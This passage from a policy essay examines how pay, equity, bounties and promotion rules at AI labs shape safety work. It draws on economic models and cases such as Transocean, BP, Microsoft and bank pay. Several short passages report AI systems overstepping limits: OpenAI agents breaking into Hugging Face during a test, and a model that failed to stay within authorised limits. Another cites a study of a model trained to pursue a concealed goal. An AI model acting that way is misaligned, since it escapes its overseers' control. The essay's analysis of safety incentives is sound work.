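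Labs could pay for such reports from a fund that they finance in advance. Ten awards a year of $2 million each would cost $20 million, about 0.3% of OpenAI's annual stock pay. An independent panel would have to decide which reports deserved an award, based on whether the evidence the employee had at the time justified delaying or changing the launch. The panel could not wait for harm to occur, because a good report prevents the harm that would have confirmed it.

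## The case for rewarding safety work, and how safety metrics are gamed

A bounty pays for a single report, but most safety work is routine. Evaluators build tests, run them on each new model and often find nothing dramatic. The fifth proposal would reward that work through bonuses and promotion, so that staff have as much reason to do it as to launch products or raise benchmark scores (results on standard tests of a model's abilities).

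Suppose a promotion at a lab is worth $500,000 in extra equity. An engineer has a 40% chance of getting it if she spends the year on a launch, but a 15% chance if she spends it on evaluations, because she has less to show at the end. Choosing evaluations therefore costs her $125,000 on average. The most ambitious engineers may drift towards launches even if nobody at the lab opposes safety and managers sincerely praise evaluations.

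Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control future AI systems, made a related complaint when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His complaint was more about resources than pay, but engineers choosing where to build a career could presumably see the same priorities.

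The labs' published research is consistent with this. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to train models on human feedback, which also makes products more helpful. None was about containing a model that might be working against its developer. The count leaves out unpublished work, and labs have since published on several of the neglected topics. Still, a general bonus for "safety research" would probably go first to work that also helps sell the product.

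### Why rewarding launches drains evaluations

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model of this problem. Its opening example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

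In the model, an employee has limited attention, and each hour she spends on one task makes an hour on another more tiring. On a fixed salary she still works a reasonable week, because most people get some satisfaction from their job, and she is willing to divide her time as her manager asks. If the company then starts paying by results for one of her tasks, she moves her time to it because hours on the other task earn her nothing extra.

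Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary works 40 hours a week, 25 on launches and 15 on evaluations. Launch work is worth $400 an hour to the lab. The first 15 hours of evaluation each week are worth $1,000 an hour, because they catch flaws that would be expensive later, and further hours add little. The lab then offers her $50 for each hour of launch work.

| Each week | Fixed salary | Salary plus launch bonus |
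|---|---|---|
| Hours on launches | 25 | 50 |
| Hours on evaluations | 15 | 0 |
| Value of launch work | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Value of evaluations | $15,000 | $0 |
| Cost of the bonus | $0 | $2,500 |
| Left for the lab, before salary | $25,000 | $17,500 |

The bonus gets her to work ten more hours and doubles her launch work, but leaves the lab $7,500 a week worse off. The lab may well think the bonus is a success, since it can count launches but not the flaws nobody looked for.

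The tasks may compete less fiercely than this. If the lab can measure launch work accurately and can't measure evaluations at all, the model gives the best bonus for an hour of launch work as:

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of an extra hour on launches, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on evaluations, and k is the number of evaluation hours lost for each extra hour on launches. If B₁ is $400 and B₂ is $1,000, the best bonus is $100 when k is 0.3 and zero when k is 0.4. If k is higher than 0.4, the lab would do better to discourage launch work. In the full formula, the bonus is also smaller when the measure is noisy and the employee dislikes uncertain pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the unmeasured task is essential and competes directly for the same hours, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

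This suggests that a lab should cut its rewards for launches before it creates a reward for safety. Since rules can replace rewards where performance is hard to measure, it can also forbid any launch until the evaluations are finished, or it can split the jobs between different people. In the model, a company does best to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones, which also supports paying risk evaluators a fixed amount in cash. But splitting the jobs has a drawback when doing one helps with the other, and the engineer who built an AI model may be best placed to notice its flaws.

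Equity rewards launches even at a lab with no launch bonus, but it probably has little effect on how an engineer spends an ordinary week. An engineer with $6 million of equity gains $60 if her work on one feature raises the company's valuation by 0.001%. The chance of a promotion worth $500,000 matters far more. Equity mainly affects rare decisions that substantially change the valuation, such as whether to report a flaw that would delay a launch.

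### Transocean's bonuses for 2010

A lab could also try to measure safety and pay for it directly, as the drilling contractor Transocean did. On 20 April 2010, its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting a vast oil spill. Transocean nonetheless called 2010 the "best year in safety performance in our company's history" in its pay report (Barr, 2011, *Bonuses come first at Transocean*).

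Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011) explains how the company reached that conclusion. A quarter of each executive's cash bonus depended on two equally weighted safety measures. One was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. The other was a severity score, which gave each incident points for how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death.

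| Year | Injury rate | Severity score | Deaths | What the board did to bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 | Cancelled the safety part |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | Cancelled the whole bonus |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | Cancelled half of the safety part |

(The 2008 severity score uses the method that the company adopted in 2009. The 2010 deaths are the nine Transocean employees killed on the rig.)

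Both measures improved every year while deaths rose from two to nine. The fleet's incidents in 2010 scored 7,133 points in total. Even if each of the nine deaths counted separately, they added only 270 points, less than 4%. At 30 points per death, another 17 deaths would still have left the company within its target. The score added up hundreds of incidents, so one disaster had little effect on it.

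The formula would have paid 115% of the target for safety. At the suggestion of the chief executive, Steven Newman, the board cancelled the half based on the injury rate, but it paid the half based on severity at well above target. Newman received a total bonus of $374,062, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). About $140,000 of that was for safety. After the press noticed, senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

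The board's discretion softened the formula's result, but executives could not have predicted how. The SEC asked Transocean to explain why it had withheld bonuses over deaths in 2008 and 2009 and then paid them for 2010, and the company responded by letter (Transocean, 2011). In its amended filing, it attributed the harsher decision for 2009 to several deaths close together in four regions. Executives still lost less pay over nine deaths in 2010 than over four in 2009.

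The explosion came from how several companies had handled one well, and the bonus scheme probably did not cause it. But the scheme rewarded executives for watching numbers that barely reflected conditions at that well. A lab that paid staff for a low average rate of harmful answers would have the same problem, because the rate could fall every quarter while the chance of one catastrophic misuse rose.

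### Injury rates and under-reporting

Rewarding people for low incident counts can also discourage them from reporting incidents. BP's refinery in Texas City tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180 people. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The panel also concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from this kind of disaster.

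GAO estimated from a survey that 22% of US manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates in 2010, and 14% rewarded safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard. Experts told GAO that rewarding low rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries, especially if the reward was large, the injury was easy to hide, or a whole team would lose its bonus over one report. Customers may add to the pressure to keep reported rates low. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rates rewarded workers for low rates, compared with 13% of the others.

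There is much less research than the experts' warnings might suggest. GAO found only two studies that tested whether rewards changed reporting, one for each kind of reward, and neither found an effect. Both relied on workers' beliefs about reporting, so they could easily have missed hidden injuries. Three other studies found that incentive programmes reduced injury rates, but a lower recorded rate can mean fewer accidents or fewer reports. Only one of the three separated the two kinds of reward, and it found that injury rates fell only when companies rewarded behaviour.

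Most of the studies GAO reviewed dealt with a company's wider safety culture, and 16 of 21 found that a good one helped. Three of the four that covered reporting found that people reported more when managers encouraged open discussion and workers did not fear blame. A lab that punishes staff for reporting bad news is therefore unlikely to fix the problem by adding a bonus.

According to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012), the US workplace safety regulator prefers rewards for identifying hazards or helping to investigate accidents and near misses. It suggests rewards such as T-shirts for safety committee members and modest prizes for good ideas. Rewards this small won't compete with a $500,000 promotion, but they give people less reason to invent hazards than large ones would, and may do less to weaken the moral motives that many safety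 staff already have.

### Microsoft's security pay

Microsoft is a closer comparison for an AI lab. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into US officials' email accounts on Microsoft's cloud service, and a government review board later called the company's security culture inadequate. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress the next month that a third of the individual performance part of each leader's bonus would be based on security. That summer the company also made security part of every employee's performance review.

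Before the new formula took effect, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his 2024 cash bonus because of the security failures, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, because most of it was in shares.

According to its 2025 proxy statement (the yearly report to shareholders on pay and voting), Microsoft based 30% of Nadella's cash bonus and 50% of other top executives' on three categories, one of which was security. If the categories counted equally, security determined 10% of his cash bonus. But 83% of his target pay was in equity and less than 5% was salary, so security determined between 1.2% and 1.7% of the total. The indicators included customer trust, a "security mindset culture" and reduced cybersecurity risks. Criteria this general are hard for executives to game, but also hard for shareholders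 to check.

Nadella's pay fell from $96.4 million to $90.6 million the following year, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella*. The article attributes his failure to earn a full bonus to weak revenue from Xbox, the games business. Security may have improved enough for him to earn all of the bonus tied to it, but that amount was small.

### Environmental and social targets

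Many large companies now tie some executive pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as lower emissions. These resemble safety goals because much of the benefit goes to people who don't own shares. For *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita read the pay disclosures of the hundred large US companies in the S&P 100 index. Just over half used ESG goals in setting the chief executive's pay.

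Bebchuk and Tallarita had two main objections. First, the goals usually covered a narrow part of how a company affects workers, customers or the environment, so they could draw attention away from the rest, as test scores do in the school example. Second, outsiders could rarely tell whether a goal was demanding or simply gave the executive more money. A later study by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett, *ESG Overperformance?* (2024), supports the second objection. Among large US companies that disclosed the results, about 2% reported that their executives had missed all their ESG targets, while about 22% reported that their executives had missed all their financial targets.

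Some evidence is more favourable. Shira Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, studied companies in many countries and found that ESG results tended to improve when companies tied executive pay to them. The pay may not have caused the improvement, however, because a company that has already decided to cut its emissions may also be more likely to put emissions in its bonus plan. At a lab, executives who help choose their own safety targets could likewise pick goals they already expect to meet.

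### What a lab could measure

Five measures seem the most obvious candidates for a lab, and staff could game all of them.

| Measure | How staff could score well without making models safer | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations completed | Run quick tests, or repeat old ones | Outside testers redo a random sample |
| Dangers found | Split one flaw into several reports, or exaggerate it | An independent panel merges duplicates and grades severity |
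| Incidents | Avoid looking for them, or classify them as minor | Outsiders can report incidents directly to the board |
| Audit results | Choose a lenient auditor, or prepare only for the expected questions | The board picks the auditor, who varies the tests |
| Deadlines met | Cut testing short | Evaluators can extend a deadline without losing pay |

Suppose a thorough evaluation takes 15 hours and catches 60% of a model's serious flaws, while a quick one takes three hours and catches 10%. If the lab pays $500 for each completed evaluation, an evaluator earns $33 an hour for thorough ones and $167 for quick ones. By switching to quick ones, she can complete five times as many, and the lab's evaluation count will look excellent while the lab misses most of the flaws it used to catch.

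Outsiders may struggle to spot a weak test of an AI model, because its result looks much like a reassuring one. If the tester does not try hard to bring out a dangerous ability, the model may not show it and so appear safe. Having a more determined outside team repeat a sample of the tests would show how much the first team had missed.

Paying evaluators to meet deadlines seems the worst of these ideas, because evaluations often come just before a launch, when the pressure to finish is greatest. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. A bonus for finishing on time would give evaluators a personal reason to accept such a schedule.

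A better measure would be how many planted flaws evaluators find. One team could secretly put 20 flaws in a test version of a model for the evaluators to look for. Running more quick tests would then earn the evaluators little. Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. This measure only covers the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant, so evaluators could score well and still miss new dangers.

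### Rewarding bad news without encouraging false alarms

A lab could also pay a bonus whenever an independent panel confirms a serious danger. This counters the pressure to report good news, but it pays an evaluator nothing for testing a model carefully and finding it safe. Like a bounty, it gives her a reason to exaggerate. She might also avoid checking models that other teams have already made safe, even though the lab needs someone to confirm that they are.

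Rewarding evaluators for how well they design and run a test, rather than for its result, would avoid most of this. Some scientific journals accept a study based on its design, before anyone knows the results. A lab's panel could similarly grade an evaluation plan before testing begins, then check afterwards that the evaluator followed it. She would earn the same for a well-run test whether the results were good or bad. The panel should still reward discoveries outside the plan, perhaps with a smaller sum, or she will have little reason to follow up something strange.

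Colleagues can help judge evaluators, since they often know whose tests they trust. But they may trade favours, and those with equity may prefer an evaluator who rarely delays a launch. The lab could ask engineers who fixed the flaws an evaluator found and outside testers who tried to repeat her work. It could give less weight to the views of managers whose launches she examined.

### Who decides promotions

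Taking promotion decisions away from product managers would help, but it isn't enough. For years, Google left promotions to committees of engineers from outside the candidate's team. In *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018), former Google engineer Michael Lynch wrote that he had spent much of his time fixing and testing an old data system, and a committee rejected him because it couldn't see what difference his work had made. He then began to choose projects for how they would look to the next committee. People who don't know a candidate's work may rely even more on what is easy to count.

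A panel for safety staff should therefore include experienced evaluators who read the tests themselves. The lab could also set in advance the share of safety staff it promotes each year. In the example at the start of this section, giving engineers on evaluations the same 40% chance of promotion as those on launches would remove the $125,000 cost of choosing safety work. The lab wouldn't need a new measure of safety, although the panel would still have to choose whom to promote.

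The leading labs publish detailed safety frameworks but say very little in public about how safety work counts towards bonuses or promotion. Even Dario Amodei's stock units vest with time, regardless of Anthropic's safety record. Microsoft has disclosed more than the labs have, though its security bonus determines only a small part of its chief executive's pay.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which comes closer to a public commitment. Its safety chapter calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of this listed in the code is that staff who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias. The code doesn't specify these incentives. A lab could make the commitment easier to check by publishing promotion rates and median pay for safety and product staff at the same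 level. An outside auditor would have to decide who counted as safety staff, because a lab could otherwise improve its figures by reclassifying a few well-paid product engineers as safety staff.

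## The case that pay design can do little

All five proposals assume that money influences staff and that staff influence the company. Sceptics doubt both. They also worry that payment can weaken people's moral motives, and that a debate about pay could distract governments from stronger measures.

### Whether equity sways staff

In the 2025 discussion of Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, an Anthropic employee with equity wrote that the equity hardly affected their decisions. They had argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and couldn't recall ever thinking about their equity when they did. They argued that someone who cared about their shares enough to be swayed by them would put far more effort into reducing their tax. To the employee, a person's surroundings seemed a much larger source of bias: a secure, high-status job, the fear of saying something wrong or hurting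 people's feelings, and the appeal of being in the know. They thought even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered ten times as much as equity.

The employee had pledged half of the equity to charity and had considered giving up all of it, mainly so that outsiders could see that one person at Anthropic was free of this bias. Giving it all up would have changed little else. Colleagues with similar views on giving held far more stock between them, so the employee would still have had 99% as much altruistic reason as before to want Anthropic to succeed.

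Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so never thinking about the money is weak evidence that it has no influence. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt this. Research on other professions supports the reply. When Michael Steinman and colleagues surveyed trainee doctors for a 2001 paper, 61% said drug companies' promotions did not affect what they prescribed, but only 16% believed this of other doctors.

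An experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) suggests how such a bias works. Pairs of people took opposite sides in a lawsuit, read the same file, and guessed what a judge would award. The researchers paid them for accurate guesses. When people knew their side before reading the file, those playing the injured party guessed about $18,500 higher than their opponents. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was only about $7,000. Knowing their side had changed how they read the evidence. An evaluator who already holds $6 million of equity when she opens a set of test results is in a similar position to the people who knew their side first.

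The employee may well be right that equity matters less than friends and colleagues do. But the two influences are hard to separate at a company where the average holding is $44 million, because the colleagues whose opinions shape an evaluator's views also lose money from a delay. The employee's argument is therefore a good reason to expect little from one person refusing equity, but a weaker objection to changing how a lab pays everyone.

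### Pressure on the company

A lab that paid everyone in cash would still have to keep its customers and pay its suppliers. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which it owes however well it does. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. One set of contracts, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of what Anthropic took in each month in the third quarter.

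Most of Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, depends on how much customers use its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter. That share may overstate how much revenue Anthropic would lose by delaying a release, since new models take some business from its older ones. But open models, which anyone can download, trail the leading paid ones by only about four months on average, so a lab that released nothing for six months could lose customers to cheaper rivals. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors.

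Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. Competition has already changed its safety policy. In February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion from investors, the company dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Paying Kaplan differently would not have changed what competitors were doing.

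Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepted that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed, but thought this was a reason not to let the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's own company was winning.

Even so, a lab's leaders decide how to respond to the pressure. Anthropic's have more freedom than most executives, because outside shareholders can't simply vote down its founders and, as a public benefit corporation, it need not put profit first. That freedom makes it more important that they don't each stand to lose billions from a delay. But even if the founders earned plain salaries, Anthropic would still have to pay SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month. Cash pay could tip a close decision towards a short delay, but it could not by itself make a year-long pause affordable.

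### Whether payment weakens moral motives

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels (then a little under $3) for each child collected at least ten minutes late. Late collections at those six centres roughly doubled, and they stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine at the start of the 17th week. The other four centres, which never introduced a fine, saw no such rise.

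The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents hadn't known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst it would do was charge them a few dollars. If so, the fine changed what parents expected and may not have changed their moral feelings.

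Ten day-care centres in one city is also a small sample, and the fine was tiny next to monthly fees of about 1,400 shekels. Later research on blood donation, a standard example of a moral act that payment might discourage, has mostly found the opposite. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies in 2013 and found that 18 of 19 kinds of reward had increased donations.

The size of the payment seems to matter. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, also from 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 test questions. Students who were paid nothing per answer got about 28 right on average, those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got 23, and those paid a whole shekel got 35. Among school pupils collecting for charity, however, those who received 1% of what they raised collected about a third less than unpaid pupils, and even those who received 10% collected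 slightly less than unpaid pupils.

Lab staff differ from both groups because they already earn a great deal and many also care about the mission. Like the tenth of a shekel, a $500 bonus for each finished evaluation would mean little to someone on $850,000 a year, but it might suggest that evaluation is piecework. A loss of $3 million in deferred pay would be too large to dismiss, but an executive might still treat it as the price of launching early, particularly if she expected to gain $10 million from the launch. A lab could reduce this danger by making concealment of a test result grounds for dismissal as well as for malus, so that nobody could regard the lost pay as settling the matter.

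The same research gives some support for paying evaluators a fixed cash salary. If financial rewards can crowd out conscience, equity may already be doing so, since it rewards staff for launches. Replacing equity with salary would remove that reward without paying staff for each warning. The day-care result is also a reason for caution about experiments, because dropping the fine did not bring back the old behaviour. A lab that tried safety bonuses and then abandoned them might end up with less goodwill than it started with.

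### Whether pay reform displaces stronger tools

A regulator with the power to block a launch can do so without persuading the lab's executives. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving a US government agency that power, on the model of aircraft inspections. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train very large models and each year either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Such an agency could prevent a catastrophic launch, whereas malus applies after the harm, when there may be nothing left to forfeit.

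Liability and compulsory insurance act on the whole company. A court can make a lab pay its victims, and an insurer can inspect the lab, set safety conditions and refuse to cover it. Trout finds that insurance reduces harm only if these controls outweigh the carelessness that comes from being insured. Some insurers have failed to achieve this because they encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. But unlike a change in staff pay, a working insurance scheme would charge the lab for risks that its shareholders could otherwise ignore.

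Sceptics fear that a lab could adopt a pay rule and then cite it as proof that it doesn't need regulation. Labs' lobbying gives some grounds for this fear. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who says that Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. In the same article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that Amodei's later proposals for legislation could lead to "safety-washing", with companies carrying on dangerously under a stamp of approval. They were discussing government oversight, but a pay policy would be even easier to misuse in this way, because a board can adopt one at a single meeting and weaken it at the next.

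There is little evidence that this displacement has happened. After 2008, regulators tightened the rules on bankers' pay and raised banks' capital requirements at about the same time. Regulators and insurers also need to know what staff know. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks they have fallen short, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, an agency would still depend on employees to tell it what evaluators can't see, and protected equity would make the agency's work easier. The real risk is accepting pay reform as a substitute, which a legislature can avoid by granting no exemption in return for it.

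### The slowdowns of 2026

Labs can slow down even when their staff hold equity, as OpenAI did in 2026. In August it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Altman said that the whole field would need to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The next month he told staff that OpenAI might join rivals in a voluntary pause (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

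Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

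These decisions came from companies whose leaders and staff hold a great deal of equity, so they show that equity doesn't always block caution. They are also some evidence for the Anthropic employee's view that other motives can outweigh it. But equity may still have prevented other delays, since outsiders see only the ones that happened. Suppose a lab's leaders faced ten dangers that justified a delay and acted on four. The public would see four costly delays and might conclude that equity did no harm. If the same leaders would have acted on seven had they been paid in cash, equity would have prevented three justified delays without anyone outside the lab knowing.

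Several of the slowdowns may also have been in shareholders' interests. In the earlier example, an employee with $6 million of equity did better financially by reporting a flaw once the chance of an incident passed 20%. After the Hugging Face attack, another incident must have looked fairly likely, and a leader who cared only about the share price might have paused too. A better test is a delay over a danger that the public doesn't know about and leaders consider unlikely. Anthropic's training delay comes closest, but it lasted only six weeks, smaller research projects continued, and the company had released two frontier models that same month, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

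Investors may even have liked the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day Amodei announced it. With a rise of that size, the employee with $6 million would have gained $480,000, rather than losing $600,000 as in the earlier example. But one day's trading is weak evidence, because the shares had been volatile and the essay announcing the delay also contained good news about how quickly Claude was helping Anthropic write its own software.

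Looking cautious was especially valuable before Anthropic's listing. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed within hours. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". An industry-wide slowdown would also hurt each company less than slowing down alone, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that it would protect large companies from newer competitors. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after the listing, too late to attract buyers to the offering, but most staff still had shares to sell. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing over safety is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it made shareholders wait longer for an easy way to sell.

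More than 1,100 staff also signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call to slow down, even though a slowdown could lower the value of their own shares. But a single signature among so many was unlikely to move the share price, so each person stood to lose very little by signing. An evaluator whose report would stop a launch stands to lose much more, and she usually acts without the support of so many colleagues.

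Labs could test the effect of equity more directly. A lab could give the same test results to its own evaluators and to outside evaluators who hold no AI shares, and ask both groups how dangerous the model is. If its own staff consistently saw less danger, it could repeat the exercise with new evaluators, randomly choosing which to offer equity and which to offer cash of similar value. That would help separate the effect of equity from the effect of working at the lab.

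## Did pay reform change risk-taking in banks and other companies?

No AI lab has published results from such a test, so the best evidence on pay and risk comes from banks and other listed companies. Economists have argued over that evidence since the 2008 financial crisis, which many politicians blamed partly on bankers' bonuses.

### Did pay help cause the 2008 crisis?

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 American banks and found that those whose chief executives had more to lose from a fall in the share price did worse in the crisis. This is evidence against the idea that banks collapsed because their leaders had too little to lose. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, and the median holding was about eight times a year's pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz calculated how many dollars each chief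 executive would gain if the share price rose by 1%. Banks one standard deviation above average on this measure returned 9.6 percentage points less to shareholders between July 2007 and December 2008.

Banks that gave their chief executives more options did no worse in the crash than other banks. Neither did banks that paid large cash bonuses, after adjusting for size and past performance. The chief executives hadn't sold their shares before the crash, so they probably didn't see it coming.

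The result depends on how one measures a stake. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no significant link with returns when they measured each chief executive's stake as a percentage of the bank. The safer conclusion is therefore that large stakes failed to protect banks, rather than that they harmed them.

That still gives reason to doubt that founders with billions at stake will be careful with their company. The median bank chief executive gained about $0.5 million when the bank's value rose by 1%, whereas an Anthropic founder would gain roughly $200 million. Bank chief executives' equity aligned their interests with those of shareholders, who bore much of the loss in 2008. If equity didn't prevent those losses, it seems even less likely to prevent harm to people who own no shares.

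In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up the money that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had already taken out before the two investment banks collapsed in 2008. They were responding to commentators who often cited these banks to show that pay couldn't have been the problem, because executives wouldn't gamble with so much of their own money. Bear Stearns' chairman, for example, held shares worth $963 million at their peak and got $61 million for them in the emergency sale of the bank.

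| Top five executives, 2000 to 2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start | about $800 million | about $600 million |
| Cash bonuses they received | over $300 million | over $150 million |
| Shares and options they sold | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
| Total cash taken out | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |

Both teams took out far more than their holdings had been worth in 2000, while shareholders who held on lost most of their investment. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't expect the collapse, because they would have sold all their holdings if they had. They also accept that the executives would have been richer if the banks had survived. But the executives could turn more of their pay into cash with each good year, which gave them a reason to improve short-term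 results at the risk of a large loss later.

The two papers can be reconciled. Executives can hold large stakes and sincerely misjudge a risk, yet have less reason to look for it because they have already taken out a fortune in cash. People at AI labs have cashed out even faster. Anthropic's seven founders arranged to sell about $2 billion of shares between them in the listing alone, close to the inflation-adjusted amount the Bear Stearns team took out over the whole period. However, the founders kept almost all of their shares, whereas each bank team had sold more shares than it still held at the end.

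How soon executives can cash out may matter more than how much they hold. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the research as mixed, but two of the studies it cites support deferral. Kolasinski and Yang (2018) found that US financial firms whose chief executives could cash out sooner held more subprime mortgages and were more likely to get into distress. Bennett and co-authors (2021) found that banks had a higher risk of extreme losses when pay depended more on short-term results.

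### Does high pay cause risk, or risk cause high pay?

Bear Stearns, Lehman, the mortgage lender Countrywide and the insurer AIG all paid their top managers unusually well for firms of their size, and all came to grief. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday’s Heroes*, suggest that the risk may have come first. In their model, a firm has to pay a manager:

total pay = what she could earn elsewhere + the cost of her effort + ½ × γ × β² × σ²

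Here γ is how much she dislikes risk, β is the share of the firm she holds, and σ is how much the firm's results swing. If the last term is $1 million at one firm, it is $4 million at a firm whose results swing twice as much, assuming she holds the same share. The riskier firm pays her $3 million more to put up with the uncertainty, even if she cannot control it.

They tested this on US finance firms from 1992 to 2008, comparing each firm's pay with its riskiness in earlier years, including the year it first listed. Firms whose shares had been one standard deviation more sensitive to the market later paid their top five managers 0.27 standard deviations more than other firms of similar size and type. Standard measures of how well managers were protected from shareholders did not explain the pattern. Large institutional investors, who are best placed to object to badly designed pay, held larger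 stakes in the risky, high-paying firms.

Using earlier risk doesn't fully settle whether the pay or the risk came first. A firm that had always rewarded risk-taking would have been risky when it listed and would still be rewarding risk-taking ten years later. But the argument is a good reason not to treat OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock as proof of recklessness, since competition and uncertain share prices would produce high pay anyway. If it is right, forfeiture will also be expensive, because staff will want more pay for bearing a risk that is partly outside their control.

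Investors in the firms that Cheng and colleagues studied may have wanted those firms to take the risks they did. That would support Bebchuk and Spamann's argument in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* against relying on shareholder votes.

### What happened after the UK and EU rules

Banks changed how they paid people, but it is harder to say whether they became safer. A 2022 Bank of England paper, *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, cites a finding by Cerasi and colleagues that bank chief executives' pay became more sensitive to risk after the Financial Stability Board issued its 2009 standards.

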